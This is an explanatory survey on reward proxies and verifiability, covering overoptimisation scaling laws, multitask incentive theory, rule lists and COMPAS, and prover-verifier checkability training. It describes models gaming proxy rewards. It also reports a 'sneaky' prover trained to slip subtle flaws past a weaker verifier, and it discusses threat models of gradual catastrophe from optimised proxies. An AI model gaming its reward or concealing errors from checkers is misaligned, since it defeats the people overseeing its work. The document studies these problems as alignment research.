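Halving the weight reduces utility by only about 5%, so the designer has plenty of room for error. But a weight of 0.1 is nearly as bad as a weight of zero. If all four attributes start at 4, utility is 16 before the system does anything, and any weight below one-seventh eventually leaves the designer with less utility than that. The loss is gradual only because this frontier bulges outwards, unlike the straight and inward-bending ones discussed earlier.

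The harm also comes late, because the attributes initially use only 64 of the 100 units available. If the system first puts the unused 36 into revenue and engagement quality, they rise to 5.83 each and utility rises to 19.7. After that, further gains in those two attributes require reducing diversity and well-being. A designer who evaluated the system before those reductions began would think the proxy was working very well.

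### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had found the same problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when only some of them can be measured. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills, with some error, but not curiosity or higher-order thinking.

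Suppose a teacher's wage is a fixed amount plus a bonus rate α for each point of measured performance. If she puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the employer of slightly more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of slightly more effort on thinking skills. The C terms describe how the teacher's cost of extra effort changes as she does more. C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, as when both take up her time. σ² is the variance of the error in the tests, and r is the teacher's dislike of risk.

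When the bonus induces one more unit of effort on basic skills, the teacher cuts her effort on thinking skills by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, each worth B₂. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra effort minus the value lost on the other task. The denominator lowers the bonus further, because a cautious teacher needs compensation for having her income depend on a noisy test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both kinds of effort are worth 1, each unit gained on basic skills reduces thinking skills by 0.6 units, and the tests are perfectly accurate. The best bonus rate is then 0.4, compared with 1 if the tasks didn't compete. If thinking skills were worth 2, the formula would give −0.2, which means cutting pay for better results. Since a teacher could easily lower results on purpose, the sensible choice would be no bonus.

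When tasks compete completely for a worker's effort, as they do for hours in a day, any bonus for the measured task draws all the effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is then best if the unmeasured task is essential. Their example is a home-repair contractor whose customer can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, but it assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

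*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. An employer can reward it using whatever poor measure exists, or reduce the reward for work that competes with it. The lecture also covers measures that workers can inflate by manipulation. Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. In Atlanta, where schools faced test-based incentives, investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of 56 schools.

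The manipulation case resembles the problem of convincingness. Suppose measured performance is the sum of useful work and manipulation, the employer values only the useful work, and each costs the worker half the square of its amount. At a bonus rate of α, the worker does α of each. The total benefit, net of the worker's costs, is α − α², which peaks at a bonus rate of 0.5 and is zero at a rate of 1. Rewarding a verifier's approval may likewise increase both clear reasoning and persuasion.

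### How far the comparison with employees goes

Legal scholars also use this theory. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines it with the common law of agency to analyse AI agents that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. But a model in training differs from an employee in ways that affect the formula.

A model receives no wage, and nobody has to compensate it for risk. Setting r to zero makes the denominator 1 and leaves the numerator unchanged. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that risk aversion isn't essential to their analysis. Their result on competing tasks therefore still applies wherever a model can earn more reward for correctness by giving up clarity.

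Employees are willing to do some unrewarded work, but AI models have only a loose counterpart to this. A model that has learned from human writing tends to produce text that people can follow even before it is rewarded for it. Light training for correctness probably preserves more of this tendency than heavy training does. However, a teacher's interest in her pupils may last her whole career, while a correctness reward does nothing to restore a model's readable style once training has eroded it.

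Under standard GRPO, halving a single reward does not weaken the incentive, because the normalisation step cancels the change. The developer has to weaken it in some other way, such as training for fewer steps or penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised against a proxy before the proxy stops being a reliable guide to the true reward. In training from human feedback, developers often fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers and then train a language model to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgements to track the true reward would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They treated its scores as the true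 reward and used its choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and measured how the true score changed.

It rose at first and later fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. The true reward R, counted from zero at the start, followed one of these curves:

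best-of-n selection: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Here a reflects how fast the true reward rises at first, and b how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were less prone to over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

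Gao and colleagues separate two faults in a proxy. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, each point gained on the proxy brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They therefore attribute the fall they observed mainly to the second fault, which is that the proxy can be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but not beyond it. They compare this fault to the missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

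If hurried judges measure ease of verification, their random mistakes will slow progress but, on this account, won't reverse it. A measure that rewards tidy layout and ignores whether a reader can find the errors is more dangerous, even if its scores are very consistent.

These experiments used language models from the GPT-3 series and a model in place of human judges, so they leave out any gap between what people choose and what they want. Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted well, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for the true reward. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known loophole may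 not be enough.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model the gain in true reward is at most:

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given question, and σ is the spread in their true quality. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so a developer can at most learn which of those is best. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution improves only about as fast as √(2 log N). If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the ceiling by about 21%.

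The predicted pattern closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). The formula levels off and never falls, so it shows where further optimisation stops being useful but not how much damage it does. Still, it suggests that a developer who trains a verifier on a few thousand human judgements should optimise against it only lightly, and that collecting ten times as many judgements would allow only slightly more optimisation.

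### Catastrophe from competence

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, utility can fall without limit if the attributes can. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) obtains a severe result with true rewards between −1 and 1. It considers an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed proxy based only on outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world to achieve it, which is likely to be far worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy will fall below that threshold unless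 the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

In one example, Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded based on outages and simulation tests. Random changes to the code would seldom get through review, so serious harm requires competence. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

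The theorem describes an agent that optimises far better than a model trained on school mathematics, and it depends on almost all outcomes being nearly worthless to people. So it is better evidence about the direction of the risk than about its size today.

### Getting what is easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) applies this reasoning to society as a whole. He argues that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe without a sudden seizure of power by an AI. People will build proxies for what they care about, and the proxies will gradually stop tracking it. In his example, corporations at first deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit. Eventually they raise profit mostly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft.

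The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that the scenario doesn't fit the large economic literature on agents who fail the people they work for. His example is a rich twelve-year-old who has to hire people to manage a fortune. Hanson doubts that the child is worse off, on average, for choosing more capable managers, and suspects the opposite.

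In his reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong objected that economic models of this kind assume somebody can enforce the contract, and existing institutions may be unable to do so against advanced AI. The models also seldom consider agents much more intelligent than their employers.

The child's position depends heavily on what the child can check. A cleverer manager helps the child if theft shows up in the accounts, but is a danger if the manager also writes accounts that nobody else understands. Hanson's example therefore counts against Christiano's scenario only to the extent that ease of verification keeps up with capability.

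Another objection, from history, is that people have always found measurable goals easier to pursue and institutions have generally coped. Christiano's argument depends on machine learning widening the gap between our ability to pursue measurable goals and hard-to-measure ones faster than institutions can adapt. Neither the theorems nor the curves establish how fast that would have to be.

### Remedies in the models

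If the missing attributes are known, the designer can forbid the system from changing them. In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at 4 gives a utility of 19.7, almost the maximum. Setting a floor at the current ease of verification serves the same purpose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to protect attributes this way when they are numerous and unknown.

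The designer can also keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility rises, at least for small changes, if the proxy contains the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. In their example these are always the attributes with the lowest values, so a designer who saw diversity falling behind would add it to the proxy. The guarantee requires that the system change the world slowly compared with how often the designer checks, and that it not waste resources. If the system might waste resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. If the designer also bans changes to attributes outside the proxy, and each time puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, the process converges on the best state.

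For trained models, revising the proxy means collecting new human judgements on the model's latest outputs and retraining the reward model or verifier. Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same total distance d over k such rounds adds b × d × log k to the true reward. They had not tested this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues found that retrained verifiers generally took longer to fail, which is consistent with it.

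Limiting optimisation is simpler, since the developer can stop training before the true reward peaks. The peak is hard to detect because the proxy keeps rising, but a separate set of human checks, never used for training, can reveal it. A penalty on KL divergence is a common alternative, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, and didn't improve it at a given KL divergence.

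Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports using rules and job design as well as weaker incentives. An employer who can't measure a task well can restrict the activities that compete with it, much as a gate rules out uncheckable answers. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Kim and Lee's separate solving and explaining models resemble this division of labour. Correctness and clarity no longer compete directly within one model, but an imperfect verifier still determines the explaining model's reward.

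## Rule lists and small decision trees: a stated price for each rule

A simple way to include ease of verification in a score is to count the model's parts. A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements that a person applies in order until one fits the case, with a default answer if none does. A decision tree is a branching series of questions with an answer at each endpoint, or leaf. A person can read a small model of either kind from start to finish, so designers use the number of rules or leaves as a proxy for how hard the model is to check.

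Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that searches for the rule list with the lowest value of:

R = ℓ + λK

ℓ is the share of the training data that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules (not counting the default), and λ is the penalty for each rule. This is a weighted sum, but its weight is unusually easy to interpret. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule costs as much as misclassifying another 1% of the data, so it is worth adding only if it cuts errors by more than one percentage point.

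Suppose a designer has three candidate lists, with these invented error rates:

| Rules | Error rate | R at λ = 0.01 | R at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 0.370 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 33.5% | 0.365 | 0.338 |
| 10 | 32.0% | 0.420 | 0.330 |

The three-rule list scores best at λ = 0.01 because its two additional rules cut the error rate by 1.25 percentage points each. Going from three rules to ten cuts it by only about 0.21 points per rule, so the ten-rule list scores best only when λ is below about 0.0021. The one-rule list scores best when λ is above 0.0125.

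The penalty also limits the best list to at most 1/(2λ) rules, or 50 at λ = 0.01, because always giving the more common answer takes no rules and is wrong at most half the time. Each rule in the best list must also decide at least a share λ of the cases, because deleting a rule saves λ and adds at most one error for each case it decided. This excludes rules written for a handful of odd cases.

CORELS uses limits like these to shorten its search. If the errors and penalty from a list's first few rules are already too high to beat the best score so far, the program discards every list that begins with those rules. When no candidates remain, it has proved that no other list built from the available conditions scores better on the training data. Older programs such as CART add one split at a time and don't prove that their result is the best possible.

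The search takes longer when the penalty per rule is lower. Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they frisked or searched. A penalty of 0.04 produced lists of two rules, 0.01 produced lists of three, and 0.0025 produced lists of six to ten. The full search took under a second at the highest penalty and about 27 minutes at the lowest.

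### A short list against COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica published records of people COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, and argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Angelino and colleagues used these records to test whether a model that anyone can read would predict as well as COMPAS. They kept the 6,907 people with complete records and ran CORELS ten times, each time testing the resulting rule list on a different tenth of them. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would face a new charge within two years.

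With λ = 0.005, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. The standard deviation across the ten tests was almost two percentage points, so the gap is negligible. More complex methods, including random forests, did no better. A typical list predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no new charge for everyone else.

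When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, the best list had two rules and was about as accurate as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, nearly matched COMPAS with a linear formula that used the same two facts.

The dispute over racial bias in COMPAS is about which errors matter. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, an article on regulating such tools, ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, defended it using other measures. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued that ProPublica had wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the COMPAS score, although Northpointe's own documentation also described it as a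 straight line. After allowing for a curve, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

The rule lists have a similar racial gap in their errors, although none of them uses race. The likely cause is easy to see from the rules, which use age, sex and criminal history. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Being able to read the rules lets people argue about them directly, but it doesn't make the lists fair.

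Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had wrongly included 998 people who reoffended but whose COMPAS assessments were too recent for a full two-year follow-up. It had correctly excluded people with equally recent assessments who had not reoffended. The error raised the reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

Barenstein found that correcting the data had little effect on COMPAS's overall accuracy, so the rule lists probably still match it. But on the corrected data, predicting that nobody will reoffend is right 63.8% of the time, which makes 66% accuracy much less impressive. Angelino and colleagues say that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions, and a simple model can easily match a complicated one when the data have little predictive value.

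Yes-or-no accuracy can also fail to show the value of extra information. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) studied two other sets of offenders, with ten more facts about each person, such as employment and substance use. These facts barely changed the yes-or-no accuracy of the paper's statistical model, because few people had an estimated risk above 50% and the best prediction was almost always no. But they helped the model rank people by risk. COMPAS's ten levels can also rank people, but the comparison with CORELS reduced them to two.

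Critics often contrast the two facts in a simple model with the 137 variables that COMPAS collects. Northpointe objected to this comparison, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) accepted in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. Northpointe also described COMPAS as logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, with a small set of transformed variables. If so, COMPAS is hard to check largely because its formula is secret. Publishing the formula would make COMPAS much easier to check without removing any variables, but a verification score based only on the model's size would stay the same.

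### When a simple model costs nothing

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or the number of past offences. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed data set varied by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, meaning a model that is secret or too complicated to understand.

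One reason a simple model may be as accurate as a complex one is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one may be simple. Researchers call this group of models a Rashomon set, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *REALITrees* (2026) defines it for decision trees as every tree whose score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best, where the score combines errors with the number of leaves.

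With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this definition admits any list with R up to 0.383, which includes the one-rule list above but not the ten-rule list. The one-rule list's error rate is 2.5 percentage points higher than the best list's, and it qualifies only because the score favors shorter lists. A designer who wants simplicity without losing accuracy therefore has to compare error rates as well as scores.

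Recent work has made these sets easier to compute. The method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces trees in order of score, best first, so a user can stop after any number. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) approximate the set with orders of magnitude less time and memory, and report that they regularly recover almost all of it. An expert could then reject a tree that relies on a factor she distrusts and choose another with nearly the same score, without having to express her objection as a weight.

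These sets contain only small trees, however, so finding thousands that are nearly as good as the best small tree doesn't rule out a larger model that beats them all. Ruling one out requires a direct comparison, like the one Angelino and colleagues made with random forests.

Rudin limits her claim mainly to structured data. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Rules about individual pixels are hard to interpret because a pixel's brightness, unlike a person's age, means little on its own. Language poses a similar problem, since nobody can translate a paragraph with three if-then rules. The recidivism evidence is therefore a weak guide to how much performance image or language systems might lose by being easier to verify.

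### Whether fewer rules make checking easier

Even for tabular data, the number of rules is only a rough measure of the work of checking. A rule with six conditions adds the same penalty λ as a rule with one, so an optimiser could keep K low by putting more conditions in each rule. Angelino and colleagues prevented this in the recidivism test by allowing at most two conditions per rule. The work also depends on the model's shape. A balanced tree with eight leaves classifies any case in three questions, while a list with seven rules and a default also has eight possible endpoints but may take seven questions.

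Small models make it easier to check the inputs. Rudin points out that if people make mistakes on 1% of questionnaire entries, more than half of the questionnaires with 130 entries will contain a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is 73%, and it falls to 23% with 26 entries and 3% with three. People still make mistakes with short, public formulas. Angelino and colleagues mention a transparent nine-factor score that people had miscalculated in serious criminal cases.

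Checking a prediction is much harder than checking that someone applied the rules correctly. A judge can confirm in seconds that the list predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man. But the list is wrong for one person in three, and it doesn't show which ones. The judge can at least see which facts the list leaves out. By contrast, Rudin notes that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this.

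Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people find a model's mistakes more easily when the model is small and visible. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds the results. Some participants saw those numbers and others saw only the predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. The researchers chose apartments and rounded the prices so that the groups almost always saw identical predictions.

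The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that had no model. People who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

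The researchers then showed participants a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. Using fewer features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake, which weakens the case for any score that rewards small models on the assumption that they are easier to check.

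The researchers suspect that the visible numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. People who could predict the model's output well may also have anchored on its inflated price. The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who could see its workings corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. In the fourth, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, the disadvantage returned, but a message warning that the apartment was unusual essentially removed it.

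The participants were members of the public, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that results might differ with rule lists, experts or other tasks. A rule such as "more than three prior offences" is probably less distracting than a column of coefficients. Having a readable model also helped the researchers design the three-bathroom apartment, because they could see from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

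A penalty on rules is therefore easiest to justify when experts will inspect the whole model before anyone uses it. It is a weaker proxy when users have to catch individual mistakes. Asking users for their own estimate first, or warning them about unusual cases, may help them more than removing another rule, but neither changes K, so neither improves the objective.

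## School mathematics: rewarding solutions that a weaker verifier can follow

A language model's written solution has no rules or decision-tree leaves to count, so designers need another proxy for how easy it is to check. Kirchner and colleagues used a much smaller language model's score for each solution. They rewarded a large model for correct solutions that the small one rated highly, then tested whether people found those solutions easier to judge.

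The problems were school arithmetic word problems. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and had been lightly trained on mathematical writing, including human-written derivations.

### Training for correct answers alone

In the first experiment, described earlier, the large model earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and its text later became unreadable. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

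Contractors judged solutions from the model before this training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They reliably told right from wrong in the starting model's solutions, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where human checking is most valuable.

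### Training against a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues call their alternative checkability training. They adapted it from a game for yes-or-no questions that Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). In that game, as in an interactive proof, an untrusted prover argues for a particular answer, whether or not it is right. In the OpenAI version, the verifier judges whether a proposed solution is correct.

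The researchers split the training problems in half, one half for each model, and trained in rounds. Each round starts with the verifier. It scores pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and training raises the score of the right one relative to the other. If V is the verifier's score, the quantity to maximise is essentially the logarithm of:

σ(V(right solution) − V(wrong solution))

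The function σ turns any number into a probability, so the expression is the verifier's estimated chance of choosing the right solution from the pair. In the first round, all the solutions come from the starting model. Later rounds mix in solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, always with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

The prover, the large model, is trained next. It receives a problem and a randomly assigned role. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it is instructed to include a subtle flaw and earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. Both roles use the same parameters, and a small penalty limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour.

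Both models then go back to their starting parameters for the next round. Only the verifier's training data changes, which now includes the solutions that fooled the previous verifier. A trick that worked once should stop working, so the prover has to find another. OpenAI shows two sneaky answers to the problem about Shawna's father. The round 1 answer multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. The round 3 answer multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15, and concludes that the father is 75. Its calculations are all correct, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

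Within each round, both roles earned steadily higher scores from the verifier. The sneaky solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones, but catching up took more training steps in later rounds. This slowdown might only have reflected interference between the two roles, which shared parameters, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with no helpful role. After the first round, none of these attackers beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute (the computation used in a model's initial training) within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attacker until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that these attacks are far from a complete test.

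### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this game has the outcome they want. The verifier commits to a way of scoring solutions, and the prover then responds in whatever way earns it the most. Game theorists call a stable outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's score v, between 0 and 1, and on q, which is 1 if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must meet two conditions:

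r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

Under the first condition, a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing either is. The helpful prover therefore always earns more for a correct solution than for an incorrect one. Under the second condition, if two solutions both fit the role, the more convincing one earns more. Theorem 1 states that the prover and verifier are at an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first if and only if they satisfy completeness and soundness in the strict sense given earlier.

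The argument for soundness starts from an equilibrium, where the verifier makes no mistakes about the solutions that the prover writes. If the verifier would still give some other incorrect solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution, so the two would not be at an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the prover can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions. Real language models can represent only some of these mappings, and their outputs are partly random. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find an equilibrium, and Kirchner and colleagues claim only that their method can be used to search for an approximate one.

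The theorem defines a correct solution as one with the right final answer and sets no limit on the verifier's ability, so it also doesn't show that people will be able to follow the solutions. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would satisfy the theorem by checking only the final answers, and the prover could then write nonsense in the steps before them. If the game produces readable solutions, it must be because the verifier is too weak to judge the answers without readable steps.

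### Whether people could follow the solutions

The main human study had 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgements. The researchers excluded four contractors whose verdicts were no better than chance. They assigned solutions at random and didn't tell contractors whether their verdicts were correct. As the rounds progressed, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they did as well as they had with the starting model's solutions, although the prover solved substantially more problems. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone.

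Harder problems could explain part of the poor result for the model trained only on correctness, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers excluded problems that yielded only right or only wrong solutions, which would leave a more accurate model with mostly difficult problems. But the helpful prover was also much more accurate than the starting model, and its solutions were no harder to judge.

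The training used no human judgements of legibility, so the improvement for people came from training against the small verifier. Kirchner and colleagues found this surprising. It is the study's most encouraging result because it suggests that a developer could use a small model in place of human checkers during training, at least on simple arithmetic.

The abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Only fatigue could explain the decline, since learning would have made the contractors better.

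GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the sneaky solutions are consistent with the pilot. The average portion became more valid over the rounds while the worst stayed very poor, so the flaws became more isolated, but GPT-4 could still detect them. If people find these solutions harder to judge, checkability training also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. The researchers suggest using that model to train models that criticise other models' work.

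### Three rewards, and why the strict gate did worse

Kirchner and colleagues tried three versions of the prover's reward. In the formulas below, V is the verifier's score, which in practice has no fixed range. V′ is V minus the average score of the batch of solutions the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role.

Signed relative convincingness:

- R = V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role
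- R = −V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role
- R = −1 if V′ is zero or below

Correctness-gated convincingness:

- R = V if the solution fits the role
- R = −2 if it doesn't

Convincingness alone:

- R = V, with no roles

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem. Their scores, which are invented, average zero, so V and V′ are equal.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed relative convincingness | Correctness-gated convincingness | Convincingness alone |
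|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect but convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The gated reward satisfies both of the theorem's conditions as long as no solution scores below −2. Signed relative convincingness violates the first condition. In the table, it gives the convincing but incorrect solution −0.5 and the unconvincing but correct one −1. If a solution scores below average, its correctness doesn't affect its reward. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately chose this to prioritize convincingness over fitting the role. The reward still penalizes convincing mistakes, and one that scored 1.5 would receive −1.5, the lowest reward in that column.

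Signed relative convincingness nevertheless worked best and produced all the results described so far. To compare training runs, the researchers counted how many steps the sneaky role needed to match the helpful role's scores. This number should rise each round as the verifier becomes harder to fool. With the gated reward, it fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5.

The researchers suspect that the gate made the two roles too easy to tell apart. Under the gated reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but took longer to become convincing. Meanwhile, the two roles may have settled into different styles. A solution's style would then almost always indicate whether it was correct, so the verifier could score well in training by recognising the style, without learning anything about mathematical errors.

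To test part of this explanation, the researchers trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With signed relative convincingness, the model could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last round. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout. These results fit the explanation but don't prove that style caused the poor training.

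The comparison also favours signed relative convincingness because the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for that reward and reused it for the gated one. They say better settings or more rounds might have helped. They never showed people the solutions from gated training, so nobody knows whether those were harder to follow.

Still, the result is a useful warning about gates. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewarded short answers only if they were correct, but they measured length with a fixed rule. In checkability training, the prover's reward also shapes the data from which the next verifier learns, so a gate can rank solutions in the right order and still leave the verifier with poor examples.

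Rewarding convincingness alone led to the over-optimisation described earlier, in which the prover earned high scores for mostly incorrect solutions. Retraining the verifier on those failures helped most when the verifier had between about 0.3% and 1% of the prover's compute. But attackers using the other two rewards did not always find the retrained verifiers harder to fool. Contractors judged solutions from three successive rounds about equally well, so there is no sign that the solutions became more legible. This comparison came from the same flawed pilot, though, so fatigue may have hidden an improvement. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that they lack enough evidence that this reward improves legibility for people.

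### How weak the verifier should be

Training with signed relative convincingness was similar when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father begins with a long series of phrases about introducing "useful concepts", calculates 3 × 5 as 190, and concludes that somebody paid 385 dollars.

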